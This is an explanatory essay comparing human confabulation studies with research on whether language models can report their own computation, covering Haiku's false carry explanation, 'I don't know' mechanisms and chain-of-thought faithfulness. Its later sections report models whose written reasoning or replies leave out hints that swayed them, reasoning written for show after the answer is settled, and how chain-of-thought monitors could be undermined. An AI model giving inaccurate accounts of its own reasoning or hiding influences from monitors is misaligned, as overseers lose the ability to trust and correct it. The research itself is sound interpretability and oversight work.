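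People who play along with an experimenter know that their reasons are invented, so they have not misunderstood themselves. But playing along explains less when the pictures are black-and-white faces, as in the 2005 experiment. When Grassi and colleagues used such faces with 23 people, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they had not reported, although their pupils still widened. In a Lund University thesis, Gabriel Vogel found that people still miss false outcomes even when told to look out for them. So some people really miss the switch, but probably fewer than the 2005 figures suggest. Whether or not people were sincere, the reasons they gave for switched choices sounded just like their reasons for choices they had made.

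### Explanations from the half of the brain that did not choose

In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to relieve severe epilepsy. Each half, or hemisphere, identifies what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the fingers of the opposite hand. In most of these patients, only the left hemisphere can speak. When the right hemisphere causes an action, the surgery has therefore removed the main route by which information about that cause could reach the patient's explanation.

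Michael Gazzaniga, who has studied split-brain patients since the 1960s, describes the best-known case in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right. From a set of pictures, the patient chose a related one with each hand, a chicken with the right and a shovel with the left. The experimenters asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, but he answered without hesitation. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that he began, "Oh, that's simple," and explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

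*A little history goes a long way* describes a similar test on a patient whose right hemisphere could read. When researchers showed that hemisphere the words "stand up", he stood. When they asked him why, he said he needed to stretch.

Gazzaniga calls the mechanism behind these explanations the interpreter. Because of it, a person can have no access to the cause of an action and still not notice that they don't know the reason. The patient with the shovel could have said he didn't know, but apparently that did not occur to him.

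The evidence comes from a small number of patients, and Gazzaniga's account does not give the frequency of such explanations. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) stress in *Split-Brain* that the patients differ, partly because surgeons cut more connections in some than in others. Some information also crosses between the hemispheres after surgery. Patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their visual field, even when they cannot name it. The speaking hemisphere may therefore have registered that there was a second picture, but not what it showed. These cases also cannot show how often people with intact brains invent their reasons, because in an intact brain the information can reach the speaking hemisphere.

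### What people can report

People report their thoughts more accurately while they are having them. According to *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. Doing so changes their thinking only if the instructions require information they would not otherwise have attended to.

Suppose a woman multiplies 17 by 6 aloud, saying "six tens are sixty, six sevens are forty-two, so a hundred and two". We can check her report without knowing anything about neurons. If she says that six sevens are forty-eight and then answers 108, the number she reported was probably the one she used. She hasn't explained how she knew that six sevens are forty-two, and if asked, she would probably say that it just came to her.

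Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know better than any observer could what they are attending to, feeling and planning to do, but they call this knowledge of content, as opposed to process. They describe an acquaintance who had just recalled his mother's maiden name and claimed to know exactly how he had done it. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They object that the uncle's surname is only an intermediate result, and that he has not explained how he recalled it.

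They are right about the uncle, but the line between content and process depends on the level of detail. A correct list of intermediate results, in the right order, describes a thought process at one level. The multiplication report is informative at that level but not about anything below it.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, argue that people can learn to report more. They repeated the experiment with switched faces on 30 people. After one of each person's choices, the interviewer returned the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the participant relive the choice. The interviewer asked what the participant had looked at first, how they had looked at it and what happened next, but never why. The participant turned the photograph over only after the interview. Participants detected 80 per cent of the switches after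 such an interview (20 of 25), but only 33 per cent after the usual request for reasons (16 of 48).

The interviewer knew which photographs had been switched and could have given hints, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the recordings and found no suggestions about what the faces looked like. A more serious problem is that a person can detect a switch just by remembering the face, and half an hour spent recalling its features would help anyone remember it. The result is good evidence that participants still remembered their choice, but weaker evidence that they could observe how they had made it. They gave detailed accounts of looking at a whole face and then zooming in on the mouth, but the experiment had no record of their gaze to compare with these accounts.

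### Two accounts of self-knowledge

The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that people usually answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain tomorrow, you think about the clouds and the forecast rather than search your mind for a belief about rain. If you conclude that it will rain, you answer that you believe it will.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people learn what they think by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. They have more evidence than an observer, including their silent speech and mental images, but must still work out what it means. Singh and colleagues distinguish both accounts from theories in which a mind represents its own states directly, perhaps with a dedicated mechanism that monitors them.

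Evans's procedure is a simple form of self-simulation. The person runs the process that would answer "will it rain?" and uses the result to answer a question about themselves. The report is grounded, because different thoughts about the weather would have led to a different report. But the procedure gives only the conclusion, so a person can know that they expect rain without knowing which evidence led them to expect it. It also reports what the person believes now, so someone who had no opinion about the weather until the question came up will form one and report it.

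On Carruthers's account, people infer what they report about their own thoughts. Their reports may be true, and they may draw on evidence that nobody else has, but they need not have rerun any of the thinking they describe. People confabulate, on this account, when they make the same kind of inference from misleading evidence. The split-brain patient saw his left hand pointing to a shovel and explained it as a bystander might who had seen the chicken's foot but not the snow.

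In principle, an experiment could show whether people use Evans's procedure or rely on interpretation. Experimenters would change a person's judgement about something without changing the person's behaviour, surroundings or inner speech. If the person used Evans's procedure, their report would change with the judgement. If they relied on interpretation, their report would stay the same, because they would have no new evidence to interpret.

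Conversely, choice blindness experiments change the evidence and leave the original choice alone. When participants give reasons that fit the switched photograph, this seems to favour Carruthers. However, a participant who considers the face in their hand, as Evans's procedure requires, may find that they like it. "I like her dark hair" could then be true of their new judgement but false as an explanation of their original choice. Grassi and colleagues cite earlier studies consistent with this, in which false outcomes changed people's later preferences.

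Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments comes closer to testing self-simulation. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description believed it had increased the emotional impact. Students who had read a version without the description then saw it and predicted it would have had the same effect on them.

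If these students had accurately rerun their reading with the extra lines, they would have predicted no difference. Instead, their predictions very closely matched the other students' mistaken reports, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared idea of what makes writing moving. Self-simulation was difficult here because the students already knew how the scene ended and could not return to the state they were in when they began reading.

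### Whether ignorance rules out self-simulation

People can predict and report some of their own thoughts although nobody fully understands how brains produce them. This counts against an argument that the builders' ignorance makes tempting in the case of machines:

1. To say that one process simulates another, we must be able to say what the other process is.
2. Nobody can say what a language model's thought process is.
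3. So nobody can say that a language model simulates its own thought process.
4. So a language model does not simulate its own thought process.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a simulation can match a process even if nobody is entitled to say that it does. People silently rehearsed speeches long before anyone had heard of neurons. What happened in their brains determined whether a rehearsal went through some of the same steps as speaking aloud, and later discoveries about the brain could not change that.

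The premises are also too strong. A program that reruns its own code on the same input, like the six-line program, repeats the same steps whether or not anyone knows what the code is for. Understanding matters more when the simulation is partial, because someone has to know which steps matter to claim that a shortened rerun preserves them. Most claims about language models are about partial simulations, because a single forward pass cannot in general contain a complete simulation of itself. Premise 2 overstates the builders' ignorance, since researchers have traced some of the procedures inside their models.

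Builders who understand a process can check a report about it. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, did arithmetic inside its network, so they could tell that the model's own account of the calculation was false. The account would have been just as false if nobody had checked it.

It usually takes less knowledge to refute a report than to confirm one. Nisbett and Wilson could rule out a finer knit as the reason for choosing a pair of stockings because they knew the stockings were identical, even though they did not know how a brain makes that choice. To confirm a true report, they would have needed to know what caused the choice. This may be one reason psychology has many striking examples of confabulation and fewer confirmed examples of accurate self-report. The imbalance does not show that accurate reports are rare.

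Ignorance is a deeper problem when nobody has specified the process at all, because almost anything can then count as a simulation of it. A simulation needs a translation that matches its steps to those of the original, and one is easy to find if the original is unknown and any translation is allowed. For example, a clock's positions at noon, 12:01 and 12:02 can be translated as "choosing a river", "Danube" and "six letters". Each time the clock advances a minute, its translation moves to the next step of the thought, so by this standard the clock has simulated someone thinking of a river and counting the letters in its name.

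Someone could use the same trick to defend any self-description. For example, they could defend Gemini's claim to have read its elephant poem aloud by labelling some of its activations "reading aloud". Philosophers have raised a similar objection to the idea that a brain, or a rock, carries out any particular computation.

The usual reply is to restrict the translation. Researchers must fix it in advance, and it must work in cases they did not use to construct it, including cases in which they interfere with the system. Suppose a model is silently working out whether the name of its river has more than five letters. If researchers replace the state that translates as "Danube" with one that translates as "Rhine", the model's answer should change from yes to no. The clock fails this test because it will move to two minutes past regardless of which river we assign to the previous position.

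The translation must also not compute the answer itself. If it is a large trained network, it may detect the word "Danube" in the activations, count the letters and output "six", a number the model never computed.

With these restrictions, whether a system simulates its own thinking is a matter of fact that does not depend on who understands the system. But the objection does show that someone has to propose a process, as well as specify a level of detail, to make the claim definite. The proposal can be coarse, such as "it picks a river and then counts the letters", and leave everything below that level unexplained. The report of multiplying 17 by 6 was definite enough to check in this way.

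Psychologists can seldom test such proposals directly on people. Johansson and colleagues could switch the photograph a participant had chosen, but they could not change the participant's preference. A language model is easier to check in this respect, even if its builders do not understand it, because researchers can change its activations, rerun it from exactly the same starting point and compare the results.

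## Claude 3.5 Haiku explains how it added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic ran this kind of check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 for the tens. Schools teach this method, but when the researchers traced how the network had arrived at 95, they found a different one.

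### How researchers trace a calculation

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each position. Neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network to imitate the blocks of neurons and replace them with units that are easier to interpret, called features. The network for Haiku has 30 million features, of which only a hundred or so are active at any position. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to mentions of Texas, another to numbers ending in 6.

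For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the model's answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows leading from the words of the prompt through the features to the next word of output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that contribute least. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

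Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested the hypothesis by changing activations in the original. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, Haiku wrote "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as replacing "Danube" with "Rhine" in a model that is counting letters.

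### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Ameisen and colleagues divide this path into a coarse part and a moderately precise one. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

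The network then combines "near 92" with "ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest is 85, so the estimate can be off by several units without affecting the answer. The network doesn't need to carry a 1, because the carried 1 in the written method stands for the ten in 6 + 9, and an estimate based on the whole numbers already includes that ten.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total, *f*, is above zero. Suppose that a single feature could recognise sums equal to 5, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Because the contributions are separate,

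*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

Both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the digits and recognising their sum.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activation of one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path stopped working, but the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although the same pattern would predict 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough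 size disrupted the estimate but not the last digit.

The independence of the two paths is better evidence against carrying than the answer 98, which carrying would also produce, since 39 + 59 is 98. In the written method, the tens digit depends on what the ones digits carry over, so disrupting the ones should also disrupt the tens.

Haiku also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and the feature helps Haiku predict 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Haiku evidently has a general procedure for adding numbers and has not just memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

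### Where the explanation came from

Lindsey and colleagues checked whether Haiku had added the numbers differently in the conversation where it explained itself. They traced how it produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features. Part of Haiku's explanation is roughly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph contains nothing that corresponds to carrying a 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1.

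Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Learning to predict what follows "36 + 59 =" strengthens whatever computation produces 95, while learning to predict people's explanations of sums strengthens whatever produces sentences about carrying. Nothing makes the two agree. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), suggests that the model explains maths "by simulating explanations written by people". If so, Haiku was simulating a person explaining arithmetic rather than its own calculation.

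Comșa and Shanahan interpret Gemini's account of its elephant poem similarly, as role play. On this view, the model produces the words of an assistant character who talks much as a person would. A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper carries a 1, so the explanation suits the character even though it does not describe how the network added the numbers. Human explanations of addition are common and therefore easy to imitate, but imitation helps less with a property that people do not have, such as a sampling temperature. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked an older Gemini model to estimate its own, it usually answered that it had none, and some answers were about body temperature.

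The theory that Haiku was imitating human explanations is plausible, but it is an inference, because the graph shows how Haiku produced the 95 and not how it produced the explanation. Researchers could test directly whether the explanation is grounded in the calculation by changing how Haiku calculates the sum, while keeping the answer at 95, and checking whether the explanation changes too.

### Doubts about the case

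"How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants to see the working, and Haiku's reply is a good demonstration that 95 is correct. This makes the reply less of a blunder, but it still doesn't report what Haiku did, and it would mislead a user who took "I carried the 1" as a description of what had happened. The test would have been fairer if the researchers had also asked Haiku to choose between several descriptions of its method, including the one they had found.

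The tracing method also has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. In a small test model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for only half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers add a correction for each prompt to make up for such errors, but they cannot interpret it. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where each position gets its information, without explaining them. A carry could be hidden in the corrections or the attention patterns, so the evidence that the two paths contribute to the answer is stronger than the evidence that nothing else does.

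The graph also needs skilled interpretation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a program that grouped and labelled the features in graphs for about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of its 1,885 group names referred to an arithmetic mechanism, and most of the others were names such as "digit tokens". The groups were coherent but too coarse to reveal the two paths. The Anthropic researchers found the paths by plotting how each feature responded to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

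Studies have reached varied conclusions about how other models add. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described arithmetic in several open models as a "bag of heuristics", with many neurons each applying a simple rule, such as favouring answers between 150 and 180. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent numbers as points on a helix and argued that they add by rotating the helix, like turning the hands of a clock. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, works out which month comes six months after August with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for addition.

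Some models may add in a way closer to the written method. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for ones, tens and hundreds in models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In their illustration, a model is working out 347 + 231 = 578. Replacing the activations of its ones-digit neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773 changes the answer to 573. But the models work out the digits in parallel, and the main experiments avoided sums that need a carry.

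In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B, a more recent open model. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether a column received a carry. Dalton then tried to change the carry by swapping in activations from other sums. In the finished model, one swapping method produced the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of 64 cases, and the other never did. Dalton notes that the swaps may have missed the right place, but the result raises the possibility that "I carried the 1" describes information a network contains but does not use to get the answer.

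These studies investigate how models add but don't test whether models can explain how they do it. The evidence comparing a traced sum with the model's own explanation still comes mainly from Haiku, which is now an old model. Lindsey and colleagues expect that more advanced models may show signs of more sophisticated self-monitoring.

### How Haiku comes to say that it doesn't know

The same research includes a self-report that depends much more clearly on the model's internal state. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside an assistant conversation, Haiku wrote "Pickleball". Fine-tuning discourages such guesses, and the researchers looked for the mechanism that prevents them.

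The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that the conversation format itself activates, so Haiku declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to be active by default when a name appears. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

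The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" group during the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the group during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to their expectations, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

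The mechanism can also go wrong without intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It had also declined, without intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team who is less famous than Karpathy.

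### Whether "I don't know" is a grounded report

Haiku's statement about Batkin depends on an internal state, because changing the state changes the statement. The state also takes effect before Haiku starts writing its reply, so the statement meets the internality criterion. Nobody has shown either of these things for Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59.

However, the state seems to track whether a name is familiar, while the statement is about whether Haiku has the information. The two usually go together, but in the Karpathy case they did not. Haiku therefore bases "I don't know" on a sign of knowledge rather than on the knowledge itself. It relies on a self-model, which can be wrong. It does not appear to use even a simple form of self-simulation, such as trying to recall a paper and noticing that nothing comes to mind.

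In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught seven open models new facts and tested whether each model's judgement of what it knew kept up. They measured how well each model's answer to "can you answer this question correctly?" separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the training, all seven models answered more questions correctly, but the judgement of six became less reliable. In the worst case, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while the score for self-judgement fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. The scores recovered when the researchers trained the models specifically on judging what they knew. So a model's judgement of its knowledge can remain out of date after the knowledge has changed.

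Other models may reach "I don't know" by a different route. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models on questions that had no answer or lacked the necessary information. Earlier layers built up a tendency to answer, and later layers counteracted it, often too weakly. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a model's activations distinguished real people and things from invented ones very well, but the pattern that did so was not the one that controlled whether the model made up an answer. So a model can contain accurate information about the limits of its knowledge that does not determine what it says.

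It is also unclear how much privileged access Haiku had. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku may only be guessing from the name what it is likely to know, and anyone could guess that a chatbot knows more about Michael Jordan than about Michael Batkin. A better test would use moderately famous names and compare Haiku's replies with the predictions of an outsider who saw only the questions.

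Training probably explains much of the difference between the two self-reports. A developer can check whether a model should have said "I don't know" by comparing its answers with the facts, without looking inside the network. Training can therefore reward "I don't know" when the model would otherwise have been wrong, which encourages a link between the words and an internal sign of ignorance. An explanation of a sum sounds equally good whether or not it matches the model's calculation, so training that judges only the text cannot favour accurate explanations.

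This also limits what follows from the role-play view. Haiku guessed "Pickleball" outside the conversation format, so saying "I don't know" is as much part of the assistant character as explaining sums. Whether the character's words are grounded depends on whether training has connected them to the state they describe.

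## Reasoning written out before the answer

Haiku explained its sum after it had answered, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce 95. Many newer models write their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Ordinary chatbots produce one if the user asks them to reason step by step. Reasoning models, which developers train to write one, do so routinely, sometimes for tens of thousands of words. The application may hide this text from the user.

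A chain of thought reads like someone thinking aloud. It might be the model's thought process, or a report of thinking that happens in the activations. It might also be neither, if the model has already computed its answer and then writes plausible steps that lead to it.

### Two jobs for one sentence

Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 step by step. It writes "6 and 9 make 15, so I write 5 and carry the 1", then "3 and 5 and the carried 1 make 9", and finally "95". The model can read the sentence about carrying and depend on it in later steps, as a child adding the tens looks back at the small 1 above the column. The sentence can also describe what happened inside the network while the model was writing it.

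Researchers need separate experiments to test whether later steps depend on the sentence and whether the sentence describes the computation behind it. To test dependence, they can change "carry the 1" to "carry nothing" and let the model continue. If the model relies on the sentence, it should arrive at 85. To test the description, they would have to apply the grounding test and change the computation instead.

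A sentence can be essential to the later steps and still misdescribe the computation that produced it. The network may have found 15 with something like Haiku's memorised entry for 6 and 9, or even worked out 95 from an estimate and a last digit before it wrote anything. Neither process involves carrying. But if the model uses the written 1 in the next step, then writing the sentence does perform a carry in the text. Haiku's explanation contained almost the same words, but Haiku wrote them after it had the answer, so they played no part in the sum.

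When a calculation needs more steps in a row than a model's layers can perform, some intermediate results must pass through the text. In a standard network, each layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions in the text, but no activation passes from the last layer back to the first. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, as part of the text.

A language model's chain of thought is still an incomplete record of how it reaches an answer. Unlike SHRDLU, the model has no instruction to record its own procedures, and it runs many layers of computation to produce each token. At best, the chain of thought describes the model's thinking at one level of detail, like the report of the woman who multiplied 17 by 6 aloud.

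A model can also simulate itself in writing. To find out whether the name of the river it would pick has more than five letters, a reasoning model can write "Danube" in its hidden text and count the letters before it replies. This is self-simulation at the level of picking a river and counting letters, but it does not meet Lindsey's internality criterion, because the reply depends on written words.

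### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In the best-known experiments on chains of thought, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) traces the history of this work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biasing features of a prompt could influence language models' answers without being mentioned in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. These models had much more room to mention a hint, but they often left it out, mentioning it as little as 25 per cent of the time.

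*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to twelve open reasoning models and six kinds of hint. It also compared the reasoning with the reply that follows it. The gap was widest in three models:

| Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Replies that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

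These figures come from an automated keyword search, so they are approximate, but the gap is too large to be a counting error. A user who sees only such a reply misses what the model had just written about the hint. Lack of access cannot explain the omission, because that text was still part of the model's input when it wrote the reply.

The overall rate of acknowledgement depends on how it is measured. It was 69.7 per cent when a Claude Sonnet model judged the reasoning and 82.6 per cent when an automated pipeline that began with keyword matching did. The two methods differed most on hints that invited the model to agree with the user. One likely reason is that a model can mention a user's opinion without acknowledging that the opinion influenced its answer. Models from every family also acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

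If a hint influenced the answer but isn't mentioned in the written reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete, but its steps may still have contributed to the answer. The hint may have made the model more likely to begin with a consideration in favour of C, and the later steps may have followed from that. In that case, the hint affected the answer through the written steps, and every sentence contributed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes "influence", which is why a model gave an answer, from "process", which is the steps it took to get there. A chain of thought can describe the process correctly but leave out the influence, just as a shopper swayed by the position of the stockings might truthfully report only that the right-hand pair came to seem finer.

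A model's failure to mention a hint is also weaker evidence of self-ignorance than the denials Nisbett and Wilson heard from their shoppers. The model may have learned from human writing that solutions to exam questions don't discuss such things. Even without the hint, random token sampling might have changed the model's answer from one run to the next. Researchers can account for this by running each version of the question many times, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with a shopper.

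A correct mention of the hint is not much evidence of introspection either, because anyone who saw the question and the model's answer could guess that the hint played a part, without access to the model's internal process. Hint experiments are good at exposing omissions, but they cannot confirm that a model knows how it reached an answer.

### The carry in the activations and the carry in the text

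Addition is better suited to questions about process, because the intermediate steps of the school method are known exactly. Number the columns from the right, and let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the two digits in column *i* and *c*ᵢ the carry that enters it. The column's total is

*r*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ

The last digit of *r*ᵢ goes into the answer, and the next column receives a carry of 1 if *r*ᵢ is 10 or more. Dalton used this method to compare the carries in Olmo-3-7B's activations with the carries in its written reasoning.

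Olmo's developers publish snapshots of the model from successive stages of training, and Dalton used three of them. The early snapshot had learned from example answers. The middle one had also learned from judgements of which answers were better. The finished model had then gone through reinforcement learning, with a reward given whenever an automatic check confirmed its answer.

At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, Dalton's classifier for carries was right 71 per cent of the time for the early snapshot and 74 per cent for the finished model. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the classifier did little or no better than guessing. Later training had hardly changed the classifier's accuracy.

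The classifier's success does not mean that the model used the carry. To test for that, Dalton chose sums in which a reversed carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. If the digits in a column are 2 and 4, for instance, the total is 6 without a carry and 7 with one, and neither total sends a carry to the next column. Dalton then tried to reverse the carry inside the network in three ways:

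- Pushing the activations in the direction that the classifier had used worked no better than pushing them in unrelated directions.
- Copying in activations from a sum with the opposite carry, at the eight tokens just before the column, never produced the predicted answer.
- Exchanging about half of the activation's dimensions, which an algorithm had learned to select, did so in 12.5 per cent of cases for the finished model but only 1.6 per cent for the early snapshot.

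Nobody has shown that the carry in the activations controls the answer. Dalton points out that the carry may be spread over many places or stored in a form these methods cannot isolate. The interventions also left most of the surrounding text unchanged, so the model may have recomputed the true carry from that text. Or the model may not use the carry in its activations at all.

It was much easier to show that the written reasoning mattered. Dalton found ten sums that both the early snapshot and the finished model could solve when they answered at once, but that the early snapshot got wrong when it reasoned in writing. Dalton then gave each model all of the early snapshot's faulty reasoning up to the answer. The early snapshot gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The finished model gave that wrong answer seven times and the right answer three times.

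To measure individual steps, Dalton prevented the model from attending to one written step and compared its predictions with those it made from the full text. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of the next token *x* with the full text and *Q*(*x*) its probability with the step blocked. The difference between them is

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. *D* is zero if blocking the step makes no difference. Dalton averaged it over the tokens of each later step and over those of the answer, and took the largest of these averages as the blocked step's importance.

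Steps that applied a carry mattered more in the middle snapshot and the finished model than in the early snapshot, so the increase began before reinforcement learning. It did not always come with better answers. Writing out the reasoning raised the finished model's accuracy from 86.9 to 93.1 per cent, but the middle snapshot's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 80.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The early snapshot improved by five points, which could also be chance, so the results do not establish that the finished model benefited more from writing out its reasoning than the early one did.

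When Dalton let the models write their own continuations, blocking the step that applied a carry did no more damage than blocking a random step. The model could usually get the carry from the previous step, where it had written something like "the output is 2 with a carry of 1". Blocking both steps disrupted the finished model more than blocking a random pair. Some of the disruption affected other digits or stopped the model from finishing, so the missing carry did not cause all of it.

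### Which thought produced the answer

Dalton's results suggest that either of these processes can be the model's real thinking, depending on the run. On 100 sums with two or four digits, the early snapshot and the finished model got 99 and 98 per cent right without writing any reasoning, so they had some silent way of adding. When Dalton supplied two-thirds of a written solution and then demanded the answer, accuracy was only 17 to 22 per cent. With the whole solution, it was 89 to 96 per cent.

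Dalton warns against concluding that the models forgot the answer partway through the calculation. The many partial results in a half-finished calculation may lead a model away from an answer it could still compute. But the figures show that a model's ability to add silently is not enough to predict what it will do once it has begun to write.

In the ten faulty cases, the silent method would have given the right answer, but the models usually gave the wrong answer that appeared in the written reasoning. On those runs, the written reasoning was therefore part of the process that produced the answer. It is less clear whether the models followed the calculation or copied a result from its last lines. In the three cases where the finished model recovered, it presumably recalculated at least part of the sum.

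Written reasoning can also be for show. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* summarises 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who used classifiers on activations to identify models that settled on an answer early and then kept writing as if still working it out. Dalton notes that earlier research found many written steps unnecessary, though less so for harder problems. A sensible test for any given answer is to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, those steps are part of the thought process. Otherwise, they may still report the process accurately, but only interventions on the activations could show this.

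Dalton's exchange of reasoning between snapshots is especially good evidence that text can be useful without being a report of the model's activations. The early snapshot got 89 of the 100 sums right with its own reasoning and 96 with the finished model's. Since the early snapshot had not written the finished model's reasoning, that text cannot have helped by describing the early snapshot's activations, and instead helped as a clear worked solution helps any reader.

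Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so it would be expected to favour written steps that lead to them, whether or not those steps describe the model's activations.

Dalton studied a single family of small models, mostly on addition. In subtraction, the importance of written borrows differed less between snapshots. A larger model might handle its carries differently, and most tasks people give chatbots have no list of correct intermediate steps to compare the text against.

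### Reasoning that is not written down

Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity. A monitor, usually another language model, only has to predict some property of the model's behaviour from the text. The text doesn't have to be an accurate self-report for this, and it can be revealing even when it leaves things out. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

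This depends on the model doing its important thinking in the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two properties that could undermine it: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

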